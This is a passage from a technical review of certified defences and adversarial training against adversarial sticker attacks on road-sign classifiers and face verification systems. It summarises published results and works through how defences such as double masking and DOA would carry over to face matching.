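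These figures also allow a rough estimate of Clipped BagNet's accuracy against two patches. Two 1% patches reach about 50 of the 676 windows in the example, almost the same as one 3% patch. Against one 3% patch, Clipped BagNet has a certified accuracy of 45.9% on Imagenette and 3.1% on ImageNet. Its results for two 1% patches would probably be similar, or somewhat lower if the attacker can place each patch where it does the most damage. PatchCleanser's measured results for two such patches are far better, at 89.2% on Imagenette and 45.8% on ImageNet, but it takes much more computing time.

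### Guaranteeing a warning instead of an answer

A weaker guarantee allows the system to give a wrong answer under attack, as long as it raises an alarm. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that slides a grey square over the image one pixel at a time and classifies each version. For handwritten digits 28 pixels wide and a 5-pixel patch, the square is 7 pixels wide and has 22 × 22 positions. A three-by-three block of these positions always hides the patch completely, so the correct label should fill that block. If two different labels each fill such a block, the system raises the alarm.

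*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a method named HiCert. Simpler detectors raise an alarm when any masked copy receives a different label from the full image. They can certify an image only if the classifier labels all its masked copies correctly. HiCert can also certify images with some wrongly labelled copies, provided the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold, such as 0.8. It therefore raises an alarm when any masked copy has a different label or a confidence below the threshold.

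The proof relies on the copy of the image whose mask hides the patch, because the attacker cannot change that copy. If the classifier labels it correctly, that label differs from the wrong label on the attacked image, and the mismatch triggers the alarm. If the classifier labels it wrongly, its confidence is low, which also triggers the alarm.

With a 2% patch and a threshold of 0.8, HiCert raises certified accuracy from 69.3% to 82.0% on ImageNet and from 74.3% to 91.7% on German road signs. An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and the alarm will catch every harmful version. However, HiCert also raises false alarms on 48.6% of the clean ImageNet images that the classifier labels correctly, compared with 16.0% for the simpler rule. That rate might be acceptable at a checkpoint where staff can examine each case, but a car that has to act on its own could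 not ignore that share of the signs it passes.

Both papers define the attack as one square patch. The simpler rule, which only compares labels, extends to K patches in the same way as PatchCleanser, but with fewer masked images. A certified warning requires the correct label under every combination of K masks, whereas a guaranteed answer requires it under every combination of 2K. With 36 mask positions and two patches, the warning needs 666 masked images and the answer needs 66,711. A certified warning is therefore the more realistic goal for a defender who expects several stickers and has a safe fallback.

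### CertMask's claim about several patches

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking and reports better results than PatchCleanser. On ImageNet, with one 2% patch, its certified accuracy is 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them hide the patch wherever it lies, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all masked copies receive the same label, it outputs that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

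Their four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover every position k times. They do not show that the voting rule then produces the right label, and a simple case suggests that it may not. In the 2% setting, their formula gives 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them hide the sticker on a stop sign and a seventh hides most of it. The classifier labels those seven masked copies "stop" and the other 1,169 "speed limit 45". Because "stop" appears seven times instead of exactly six, the program outputs the majority label, "speed limit 45", which is wrong.

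It is thus unclear whether the reported 75.5% is a guarantee of the right answer. It is close to the 74.3% that PatchCleanser reports for Minority Reports, a method that guarantees only a warning. The two figures may be similar because both methods examine the image under one mask at a time, but the published theorems don't settle this.

The method also saves less computation than it appears to. Lyu and colleagues point out that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But their method uses 1,176 masks per photograph, whereas PatchCleanser starts with 36 and needs only 666 masked images to certify a photograph against one patch.

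Lyu and colleagues state that their guarantees still apply to several patches if the patches are not dispersed beyond the coverage region. In the 2% setting, all the stickers together would have to fit into a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which amounts to one patch with gaps in it. The claim does not cover stickers at opposite ends of a road sign.

### Pictures with several labels

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certificates to multi-label classifiers, which list every kind of object in a picture. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question ("Is there a bus?") and protects each answer with an existing certified defence. The basic certificate covers several patches whenever the existing defence does. With PatchCleanser as that defence, it would therefore extend to K patches in the same way, and would also need more masked images as K grows.

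The tighter certificate works only for one patch. Suppose a patch can hide the bus only from the top left corner of the image, and the cyclist only from the bottom right. A single patch cannot do both, so the certificate can count one of the two answers as safe. An attacker with two patches can hide both objects, so the certificate loses this advantage.

Jacob and colleagues report that a defence built on PatchCleanser achieves a certified average precision of 44.9% on COCO, compared with 85.3% on clean images. Average precision here is similar to the metric used for object detectors, but it ignores where the objects are. The undefended classifier scores 91.1% on clean images, so the defence lowers the clean score by about six points.

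## What changes when the task is face matching

Researchers designed the defences described so far to protect a label chosen from a fixed list. A face verification system has no such list and only accepts or rejects a match. The case for using the same defences there rests on four premises:

1. The stickers change only a small part of the photograph.
2. A program can find the stickers, or cover every place where they might be.
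3. The rest of the face is enough to identify the person.
4. The rule that combines the results still works when the only answers are "accept" and "reject".

### Where attackers put stickers on a face

Stickers make local changes to a face, as they do to a sign, but many physical attacks on face recognition use other methods. Of the 40 attacks in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 13 use stickers, 12 use hats, glasses or masks, 5 use make-up, and 10 use light, such as lasers or projected patterns. Relighting a face can change nearly all of its pixels, so a defence that covers small regions doesn't help. A patterned medical mask is local, but it leaves little of the face to compare.

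Attackers have fewer places to put stickers on a face than on a road sign. Many face recognition systems check for a live person, such as by looking for blinking or mouth movements, so a sticker over the eyes or mouth may reveal the attack. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses one rectangular sticker on the forehead and describes earlier attacks that put an adversarial pattern on glasses frames or a hat.

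In *On adversarial patches* (2019), Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues tested three patch positions against ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network: large glasses frames, a 14 by 5 centimetre forehead sticker and a nose sticker. Before the attack, the attackers' photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 to their own identity and less than 0.30 to the person they wanted to imitate. With the printed glasses, the average similarity was 0.305 to their own identity and 0.363 to the target, and with the forehead sticker it was 0.323 and 0.391. The nose sticker did not work once printed.

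A closed-set identification system, which picks the closest name from a list, would choose the target in both cases. A verification system with a threshold of 0.40 would match the attacker to neither person, so the same photographs would count as successful evasion but failed impersonation. The averages come from only five test photographs with glasses and three with the forehead sticker, but they show why a success rate from closed-set identification doesn't carry over directly to verification.

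### FaceAdv's three stickers

The closest face equivalent of the road-sign attack is FaceAdv, which Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*. It puts three separate stickers on the face. Shen and colleagues chose five candidate sites (the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose, and the two folds from the nose to the corners of the mouth) and tested all ten combinations of three.

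The best three sticker positions were both brows and the bridge of the nose against FaceNet, and the left brow, the bridge of the nose and the left fold against ArcFace. In the standard test, each sticker was 90 pixels wide on a 600 by 600 pixel template, so the three covered at most 6.8% of it.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded, first with stickers added digitally and then with printed ones.

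| Network | Evasion, digital | Evasion, printed | Impersonation, digital | Impersonation, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.0% | 75.0% | 63.2% | 4.2% |
| CosFace | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 29.2% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 54.2% |

Evasion survived printing much better than impersonation did. Shen and colleagues describe 3,300 video frames per network for the printed impersonation test, but the three success rates exactly match 1, 7 and 13 successes out of 24. The rates may therefore be based on pairs of attacker and victim. If so, the differences between networks are less certain than they would be with 3,300 frames behind each rate.

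In digital impersonation tests against ArcFace, widening each sticker from 80 to 100 pixels raised the success rate from 16.9% to 56.7%. Shen and colleagues also state that attacks with more stickers generally succeed more often, but adding stickers also increases the total area covered, so the improvement may not come from the number of stickers itself.

FaceAdv tested closed-set identification, using a classifier trained on top of each face network to choose among ten volunteers and 143 people with many photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Evasion succeeded if the classifier ranked anyone other than the wearer first. To evade a verification system, the stickers would have to push the wearer's similarity to the enrolled image below a threshold, which could be easier or harder. FaceAdv shows that several small stickers can mislead strong face networks, but not how often they would get someone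 past a check against an enrolled image.

### Finding the stickers, or covering where they might be

Face systems carry out part of the defence before the network receives the image. They locate landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotate, scale and crop the photograph so that these always appear in about the same place. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the simplest version, which lines up the eyes. It also cites a result in which alignment raised FaceNet's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

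After alignment, a sticker on the left brow has nearly the same coordinates in every photograph. Zhao and Stamm's defender would need an extra step to correct the perspective of a sign seen from the side, but face systems already make this correction during alignment, at least for moderate head turns. The defender of a face system can therefore prepare masks for the brows, nose, cheeks and forehead in advance, and can ignore the background.

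Searching for suspicious patterns is less promising, because an attack may not contain any. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) use ordinary decorative stickers and optimise only their position and angle. Every defence in the DIFFender comparison did only moderately well against this attack, called RHDE. In physical tests on faces, it succeeded in up to 98.46% of video frames while the wearer moved their head. People also wear glasses, plasters and make-up for harmless reasons, so a program that flags anything unusual on a face would raise many false alarms.

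The positions where a sticker succeeds tend to cluster. Wei and colleagues took 2,000 face images and tried one sticker at every permitted position on each, against FaceNet. Among the faces where at least one position fooled the model, the successful positions formed clusters in about 97% of cases, and a single cluster in about 60%. An attacker can use this clustering to search faster. A defender could use it to decide where to place masks, but would have to estimate the clusters from a face that may already carry a sticker.

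### Whether the rest of the face is enough

Face matching has to distinguish a person from millions of strangers, whereas a stop sign only has to differ from a few other signs, so it stays recognisable with much of its surface hidden. Much of the information that distinguishes faces seems to lie around the eyes, though the evidence is indirect. Pautov and colleagues found that patches closer to the eyes generally worked better. In Shen and colleagues' heat maps for four people and three networks, the hot areas lay mostly near the eyes, nose and mouth.

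Attackers usually leave the eyes uncovered, which should help the defender. But a mask has to be wider than the sticker it hides, because the defender doesn't know exactly where the sticker is. On ArcFace's input of 112 by 112 pixels, a FaceAdv sticker would be about 17 pixels wide if it took up the same share of the image's width as it did originally. With six mask positions in each direction, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks 32 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the image's width. A mask of that size over a brow sticker can easily hide the eye as well. Certifying a decision against three stickers means checking every combination of six masks, which together could hide 49% of the image.

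Inpainting the gap creates a different problem. Any plausible red surface will do for a road sign, but a plausible nose may not match the person's own. The inpainting program has no information about what that nose looks like, so the filling could lower the similarity of a genuine pair or raise that of an impostor pair. Using the enrolled image as a guide would be worse, since it would copy features of the claimed identity onto whoever is in front of the camera.

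Face matching has an enrolled image to compare against, which a road-sign classifier lacks, so the defender can cover the same area in both images and compare what is left without inventing any facial detail. A threshold set on full faces would probably reject too many genuine users, because similarity scores for partly covered faces follow a different distribution. The threshold would therefore need recalibration, ideally for each mask.

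### Steps that rely on a list of classes

Face verification has no classes for Zhao and Stamm's ranked selection to rank. The defender knows whom an impersonator is targeting, because that is the claimed identity, but the attacker could be anyone. The defender could still run an attack in advance on many pairs of faces and record which sticker sites work best against the network in use. Shen and colleagues chose their three sites for each network in roughly this way. It is unknown whether a map of sites averaged over many pairs would match a particular attacker's sticker placement.

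Voting carries over in a simpler form, in which each altered copy of the photograph votes to accept or reject the match and the majority wins. As with road signs, copies in which the stickers remain visible can outvote the few in which a mask hides them. Softmax fusion, which adds up class scores, becomes an average of similarity scores. A sticker that greatly raises the similarity score in some copies can lift the average above the threshold even when most copies would reject the match.

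### Verification as a two-class problem

Double masking needs no list of people. The following derivation is based on the published proof for PatchCleanser, but it is not a published result for faces.

Let r be the enrolled image, t the threshold and e(x) the embedding of a photograph x. The system accepts if

cos( e(x), e(r) ) ≥ t

and rejects otherwise. Once r and t are fixed, this is a function that takes one image and returns one of two labels, which makes it an image classifier with two classes. PatchCleanser uses only the labels that a classifier returns, so its proof applies without change. The clean photograph must again get the right answer under every pair of masks, or under every combination of 2K masks if there are K patches.

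A genuine pair is certified against evasion if its similarity stays at or above the match threshold t in every doubly masked view. An impostor pair is certified against impersonation if its similarity stays below t in all of those views. A researcher could report the share of each kind of pair that is certified, as the verification counterpart of certified accuracy. Raising t makes impostor pairs easier to certify and genuine pairs harder.

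The argument still holds if the system covers the enrolled image with the same masks or uses a separate threshold for each set of masks, because the proof only requires that the same masks always lead to the same comparison.

Jacob and colleagues provide a partial precedent by applying PatchCleanser to yes-or-no questions about fixed kinds of object. A face system, however, creates a new two-class classifier for each person who enrols.

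Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* that earlier certification techniques for image classification can't be used for face recognition, because it has no predetermined classes or class scores. This is a serious objection to techniques that calculate how far an attack can move each class score, but it doesn't affect double masking, which doesn't use the scores.

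Paik and colleagues present what they describe as the first certificate for recognising people outside the training data, but it covers noise of limited size rather than stickers. They use a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, and derive how much noise can be added to a pair of face images before the decision could change. They measure the noise as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With values from 0 to 1, a sticker of 17 by 17 pixels with three colour channels can produce a change of √867, or about 29. Certificates of this kind are meant for faint noise over the whole image, and a bold sticker would normally exceed their limit. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) certifies classification by embeddings, but also only against noise of limited size.

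Nobody seems to have published a certified defence against patches for face verification. Wang and colleagues note that certified defences have rarely been used in face recognition, and the five certified patch defences they list are for image classifiers or object detectors. Lyu and colleagues, whose method appeared in print in March 2026, report experiments only on ImageNet, Imagenette and CIFAR-10.

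### A condition that alignment can break

The proof also assumes that a patch changes only the pixels it covers, but alignment can violate this. If a sticker on the brow makes the system misplace an eye by a few pixels, it rotates or scales the whole photograph differently, and every pixel changes. Covering the sticker after alignment doesn't recover the image that the clean photograph would have given.

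Such interference is plausible, since Shen and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used printed patterns on a face or a medical mask to target MTCNN, a program that finds faces and their landmarks. Both Shen's team and Pautov's team used MTCNN to prepare the images in their experiments.

A defender can restore the guarantee by masking parts of the original photograph first, then running face detection and alignment separately on each masked copy. The classifier in the proof then includes these steps, and a copy in which the system finds no face counts as a rejection. This requires more computation, and genuine users may fail more often because a mask over an eye can upset the alignment. The masks would also have to cover possible positions in the unaligned photograph, so the defender loses part of the advantage of knowing where the brows and nose will be.

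### Two simpler rules

A system that only has to withstand one kind of attack could use a simpler rule than double masking. It would make one masked copy of the photograph for each mask position and compare each copy with the enrolled image. The rule could be to accept the person only if every copy matches, or to accept if any copy matches. These rules and the example below again come from reasoning, and the similarity scores are invented.

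Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and there are four masks, each covering one part of the face. Anna is the enrolled person, and Ben is a stranger. In both attacks, the sticker is on the nose, and only the nose mask hides it.

| Photograph | Left eye covered | Right eye covered | Nose covered | Mouth covered | Every view must match | Any view may match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, no sticker | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 | Accept | Accept |
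| Anna, sticker for evasion | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.25 | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
| Ben, no sticker | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Reject | Reject |
| Ben, sticker to impersonate Anna | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.51 | Reject | Accept (wrong) |
| Anna in poor light, no sticker | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
| Anna's sister, no sticker | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.35 | Reject | Accept (wrong) |

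If the system requires every view to match, Ben can't pass as someone else, because the view that covers his nose also hides his sticker. Changing the other three scores doesn't help him. But Anna can evade recognition by making just one view fail to match, and the system also rejects her in poor light when she isn't wearing a sticker.

Accepting any match has the opposite effect. Anna cannot avoid being matched, because the sticker can't affect the view that hides it. But Ben needs only one view in which the sticker is visible and works, and Anna's sister gets four chances to be mistaken for her.

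These side effects grow with the number of views. Suppose each of 36 views accepts 95% of genuine pairs and 0.1% of impostor pairs. If the views' errors were independent, requiring every view to match would accept only 16% of genuine pairs, while requiring just one match would accept 3.5% of impostor pairs. Views of the same face tend to fail together, so the real effects would be smaller, but they could still make either rule impractical without a new threshold.

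The choice of rule depends on what an attacker would gain. Someone who evades a phone's face recognition only fails to unlock it, so requiring every view to match is the natural choice for phones. Kilany and Mahfouz mention that face verification is also used to stop people from obtaining several identity documents under different names. Evasion is the main threat there, so accepting a match from any view makes sense if staff can review the extra matches.

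### What double masking would add

Double masking gives the right answer for both attacks in the example. When Anna tries to evade recognition, her face matches only in the view with her nose covered and not in the other three. The program adds each of the four masks in turn to that view and accepts her if every score stays above 0.40. When Ben impersonates her, his face matches in three views but not in the one with his nose covered. Adding a second mask to that view never produces a match, so the program rejects him.

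Double masking would probably still reject Anna in poor light. The view with her left eye covered scores 0.36, and covering more of a genuine face usually lowers the similarity, so this view is likely to fail under every second mask too. If an extra mask never raised a score, double masking would accept and reject the same unattacked photographs as the rule that requires all views to match. It would also add protection against evasion whenever the genuine face still matches under every pair of masks. In practice, an extra mask can raise a score, for example by hiding a new beard or a pair of glasses that is missing from the enrolled image, so the two methods would differ somewhat.

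Defending against FaceAdv's three stickers requires three masks per view instead of one. With 36 mask positions, each check needs 7,806 views, including some that hide both eyes and the nose. Under the strict rule, a genuine user would have to match in all of them. Masking only FaceAdv's five known sticker sites would take far less computation. Five masks of exactly the stickers' size would cover about 11% of the template, and a single view with all five would hide the three stickers whichever of those sites they occupied. But an attacker who knew this could move a sticker to the forehead or a cheek, where Zheng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues have already placed theirs.

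## Adversarial training with occluding patches, on signs and on faces

Masking three stickers on a face can require thousands of masked views per check. Adversarial training moves most of the computation to the training stage, when the developer attacks the network and adjusts its parameters so that it answers correctly despite the attack. The trained network classifies each photograph in one pass, without masks or a search for stickers, but there is no proof that stickers can't change its answer.

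With θ for the network's parameters, training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, and L a loss that is large when the answer is wrong. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The network learns to resist the kinds of change that the inner step allows.

Adversarial training usually allows a small change to every pixel. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested networks trained this way against digital simulations of two physical attacks. Under strong attacks, the best network classified fewer than half of the stop signs with stickers correctly, and fewer than 40% of the faces with adversarial glasses. Training against the wrong kind of attack can even lower accuracy. With a patch covering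 5% of a face image, an undefended network identified 80.7% of people correctly, while one trained against small changes identified 48.3%.

### Training against one rectangle

Wu and colleagues therefore made the training attack resemble a sticker. Their Defence against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) uses one rectangle of fixed size, which may lie anywhere in the image and contain any pattern. The attack is untargeted. For each training image, the faster version works as follows:

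1. The program calculates how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. These values form the gradient.
2. It moves the outline of the rectangle across the image a few pixels at a time. At each position, it adds up the squared gradient values inside the outline, and it keeps the C positions with the largest totals.
3. It places a plain grey rectangle at each of these positions in turn, runs the network, and chooses the position with the highest loss.
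4. It keeps the rectangle there and optimises its pixels in 30 or 50 small steps to raise the loss further.
5. It adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked image.

As the network changes, the program calculates new rectangles to attack it. For faces, Wu and colleagues started from a trained network and retrained it for five passes through the data.

The gradient saves a lot of computation. A 70 by 70 pixel square has 961 positions on a 224 by 224 pixel image if it moves five pixels at a time. An exhaustive search runs the network once for each position. The gradient version needs one gradient calculation and, with C = 30, only 30 runs. But it can miss the worst position, because the gradient describes small changes and a grey rectangle replaces the pixels completely. On faces with glasses, exhaustive search gave slightly better protection.

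### Stop signs with several stickers

For the sign test, Wu and colleagues used the LISA-CNN design on 32 by 32 pixel images of 16 types of sign. They trained with a 7 by 7 pixel square, about 5% of the image, and then attacked 40 stop signs. They optimised the stickers for up to 1,000 steps against each defended network, so the attack took the defence into account.

The table shows the results after 1,000 steps. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most frequent answer.

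| Defence | Clean accuracy, all sign types | Accuracy on attacked stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| Training against small changes everywhere | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| DOA, gradient-based search | 95.8% | 84.0% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

The two DOA figures are the best of 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of steps. Wu and colleagues appear to have chosen them on the same 40 signs, so the best figure is probably optimistic. With so few signs, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%. But even the worst combination reached 71%, so DOA's advantage over the other defences doesn't depend on choosing the best combination.

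DOA increases errors on unattacked signs, from 1.3% to 7.5% with exhaustive search, although the network still classified all 40 clean stop signs correctly. If the results for attacked stop signs held for every type of sign, this version would prevent more errors than it caused only when attackers had altered more than about 9% of signs. The threshold is about 5% for the gradient-based version and 0.4% for Zhao and Stamm's blind method, but Zhao and Stamm's figures come from an attack that was not designed to overcome the defence.

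### Why one rectangle might help against several stickers

A network that has to recognise a sign wherever the rectangle lies must use evidence from the whole sign rather than depend on any one region. This should also help against several stickers, though how much depends on how the stickers' effects combine.

Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points on a clean sign, and after training no single rectangle can reduce the lead by more than 8. An attacker cuts the rectangle into four stickers. The network still classifies the sign correctly if each sticker reduces the lead by 2 points, but if each reduces it by 3, the total is 12 and the network gives a wrong answer. DOA does not train the network against the second case because it never attacks two separate regions at once. Sharma and colleagues' equal-area experiment suggests that the effect of splitting varies between networks.

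For the sign test, Wu and colleagues used the mask from Eykholt and colleagues, which consists of several small rectangular stickers. DOA worked well against it after training on a single square, which is direct evidence that protection can carry over from one patch to several.

However, the evidence covers only one layout on one type of sign. Eykholt and colleagues had placed the stickers where an undefended network was vulnerable, and Wu and colleagues kept those positions and optimised only the pattern on the stickers. An attacker who knew about DOA could search for new positions where the retrained network is weakest. The test also didn't include a single sticker of the same total area, so it doesn't show whether splitting the stickers made the attack stronger or weaker.

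Training with several rectangles would address the problem more directly. An exhaustive search would be impractical, since there are 461,280 pairs of positions for two 70-pixel squares even at five-pixel intervals. The program could instead place the rectangles one at a time, choosing the worst position for each given those already in place. Wu and colleagues tested training with only one rectangle.

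### Glasses and larger patches on ten faces

Wu and colleagues also tested DOA on closed-set identification of ten celebrities, using the VGGFace network and a training rectangle that covered about 10% of the image. The attack put an adversarial pattern on glasses frames covering 6.5% of the image. Networks trained with DOA were much more accurate under attack than those defended by randomised smoothing or trained against small changes. Training with a long rectangle worked about as well as training with a square of similar area if the training attack used enough steps. Neither shape looks like glasses, so the network had learned to resist more than the exact shape used in training.

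Wu and colleagues give exact figures for a different attack on the same ten people, a single square patch at a random position. The table shows accuracy for different patch sizes.

| Share of image covered | No defence | DOA, 100 × 50 rectangle | DOA, 70 × 70 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
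| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

DOA protected the network well against patches up to one and a half times the size of the training rectangle, with no loss of clean accuracy. Against larger patches, accuracy fell quickly. Extra stickers usually add area, so an attacker who uses several may exceed this limit even if splitting a patch into pieces does not itself weaken the defence.

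### Three stickers on a face

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, tested DOA against an attack that puts patterned stickers on the forehead and both cheeks, covering about 20% of the image. They used DOA to retrain five networks that each had to identify faces from a fixed list of 100 people, and tested evasion on one photograph per person.

Before retraining with DOA, an attacker with full knowledge of the network succeeded with stickers in 94% to 100% of cases. After retraining, VGGFace correctly identified more than 70% of people despite the stickers, and it did similarly well against adversarial glasses. DOA was considerably less effective against both attacks on FaceNet. Against an attack with a coloured grid on a medical mask, however, DOA worked best on FaceNet, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 24%. The rate stayed above 70% on the other four networks.

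DOA can therefore work against three stickers on a face, but success on one network does not reliably predict success on another. The strongest sticker result came from VGGFace, the network on which Wu and colleagues had developed the face version. Poor implementation probably doesn't explain the failures, because two of DOA's three developers, Tong and Vorobeychik, also worked on *FACESEC*. The size of the stickers may have contributed. If the training rectangle again covered about 10% of the image, the stickers had twice its area, and DOA was already losing accuracy at that ratio in the ten-person test.

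### Why unknown people are harder to protect

Tong and colleagues did not test DOA on face verification, but they compared undefended closed-set systems with open-set systems, which must match people who were not in the training data. In one test, the attacker had to find a single sticker pattern that would let ten people evade recognition. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Network | Fixed list of 100 people | Unknown people |
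|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 34% | 100% |
| FaceNet | 98% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 9% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 6% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 97% |

The threshold for accepting a match may explain part of the gap. Tong and colleagues set it to give a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.001, which is strict, so a smaller drop in similarity is enough for a genuine match to be rejected.

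Some of the effect may come from covering the face rather than from the pattern, since hiding a fifth of a face can lower its similarity. The published tables include no test with plain stickers of the same size, which would have shown how much the optimisation added. The two kinds of system also used different photographs. Still, the gap for the ArcFace networks is so large that a good result on a fixed list of people is weak evidence about evasion in verification.

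Impersonation was harder for an attacker who had to develop the pattern on a substitute network. In Tong and colleagues' open-set tests, physical attacks of this kind usually succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Training on generated pairs

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, adapted DOA to face pairs and compared it with a method of their own. In ordinary training pairs, two people often differ in pose, hair and background as well as identity. If a patch hides part of one face, the network can still tell the pair apart by pose, so training does little to teach it which facial features remain reliable under attack.

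To prevent this, Arvinte and colleagues use a generative network that separates a photograph into two codes, one for identity and one for everything else. Suppose x is a photograph of Anna and t is a photograph of Ben. The generator produces two more images:

- y combines Anna's identity with the pose and background of her own photograph, so it is a slightly imperfect copy of x.
- u combines Anna's identity with the pose, hair and background of Ben's photograph.

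The network F then learns to place x close to y and t far from u, by minimising

‖F(x) − F(y)‖² + max( m − ‖F(t) − F(u)‖², 0 )

where m is a margin beyond which the second pair no longer adds to the loss. Ben's photograph and u differ mainly in identity, so the network has to learn identity to separate them. During training, the program adds adversarial patches to the two real photographs. The patch on x pushes Anna's embedding away from y, as in evasion, and the patch on t pulls Ben's embedding towards u, as in impersonation.

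The program chooses the patch positions at random. With ordinary pairs, the network began to overfit and performed worse on new faces. Using generated pairs avoided this without the search that DOA needs. Training took 11 hours, compared with 25 for DOA with ten candidate positions, but training the generator took another 14 hours, so this method saves time only if a suitable generator already exists.

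### Impersonation and evasion by people unseen in training

Arvinte and colleagues tested both methods on 27 people who were not in the training data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random genuine pair has a smaller distance than a random impostor pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attacks were impersonation attempts using glasses that covered 2.6% of the image, a square that covered 2.5%, or a patch over the eyes that covered about 10%.

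| Training method | No attack | Glasses | Square patch | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs, no adversarial patches | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Real pairs, patches at random positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA, four candidate positions | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| DOA, ten candidate positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Generated pairs with adversarial patches | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

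DOA gives some protection to people the network has never seen. But an AUC of 0.843 means a stranger with adversarial glasses is closer to the enrolled image than a genuine photograph is in about 16% of comparisons, up from 3% without an attack. These glasses and squares were also much smaller than the DOA training patch, which covered nearly 10% of the image. In the ten-person test, attacks that small had hardly any effect.

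Under attack, the new method's AUC is 0.014 to 0.025 higher than that of DOA with ten candidate positions. With 27 people and no confidence intervals, this is weak evidence that the new method is better. Two simple steps at the time of use made a larger difference: averaging the distances for each photograph and its mirror image, and choosing a clear, typical photograph as the enrolled image. Without them, the new method's AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.773 against glasses and from 0.850 to 0.742 against the square. All the main results for DOA include both steps, so part of its apparent robustness may also come from them.

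Neither method stopped most evasion attacks. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate was 19.8% for DOA and 25.2% for the new method. Detection appears to mean that the system still matched the attackers to their own enrolled images, so about four in five evaded DOA. The 5% rate is 50 times the FAR that Tong and colleagues used. A stricter threshold would reject more genuine pairs and make evasion even easier.

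Arvinte and colleagues define the attack as a change to one connected region, and even the glasses count as one region. So their results don't show how DOA would handle separate stickers on the forehead and cheeks when the task is to match unknown people.

### A later test with much weaker results

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) presents a system that turns the camera to see a face from several angles, and compares it with DOA on 100 face pairs. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) repeats these DOA results and adds attacks made without the network's parameters. The attacker again had a single patch, this time attached to glasses and covering 8% of the image. The table gives the range of success rates over the attacks in each group.

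| Attacker's access | Impersonation, no defence | Impersonation, DOA | Evasion, no defence | Evasion, DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access (four attacks) | 89–100% | 90–97% | 98–100% | 67–96% |
| Substitute network (two attacks) | 23–28% | 16–18% | 35–44% | 30–31% |
| Queries only (two attacks) | 100% | 17–35% | 96% | 28–54% |

DOA gave almost no protection against impersonation by attackers with full access to the system. It helped much more against attackers who could only query it, who may be the more realistic threat to a commercial face scanner.

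The training attack may explain the poor results. It changed the patch in ten steps of 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, so no pixel could change by more than 20. A patch that started grey would end almost plain grey. Arvinte and colleagues allowed a total change of 160, and Wu and colleagues' longer attacks had enough steps to cover most of the scale. The network may therefore never have been trained on a strong patch. However, the appendix to *Embodied Active Defense* states that DOA used its original default settings, so the cause remains uncertain.

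DOA also lowered accuracy on unattacked pairs from 88.9% to 79.6%. Kilany and Mahfouz say adversarial training commonly has this effect on face verification, and attribute it to distortion of the embedding space. Such distortion need not harm a ten-person classifier if the ten people remain separate, but verification depends on meaningful distances between people who were not in the training data. The loss is not always large, however. In Arvinte and colleagues' test, DOA's AUC on clean pairs was only about 0.01 below that of the network trained without patches.

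The number of tests may be small partly because patch attacks are hard to standardise. *RobFR* (2020), a large benchmark of attacks on face recognition, concentrates on small changes to the whole image. It explains that a patch's effect depends on its position, shape and scale for each face, which makes a fair comparison across many photographs difficult. With several patches, an experimenter also has to decide how many to use and how far apart to place them.

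## Patch removal and detection tested on faces

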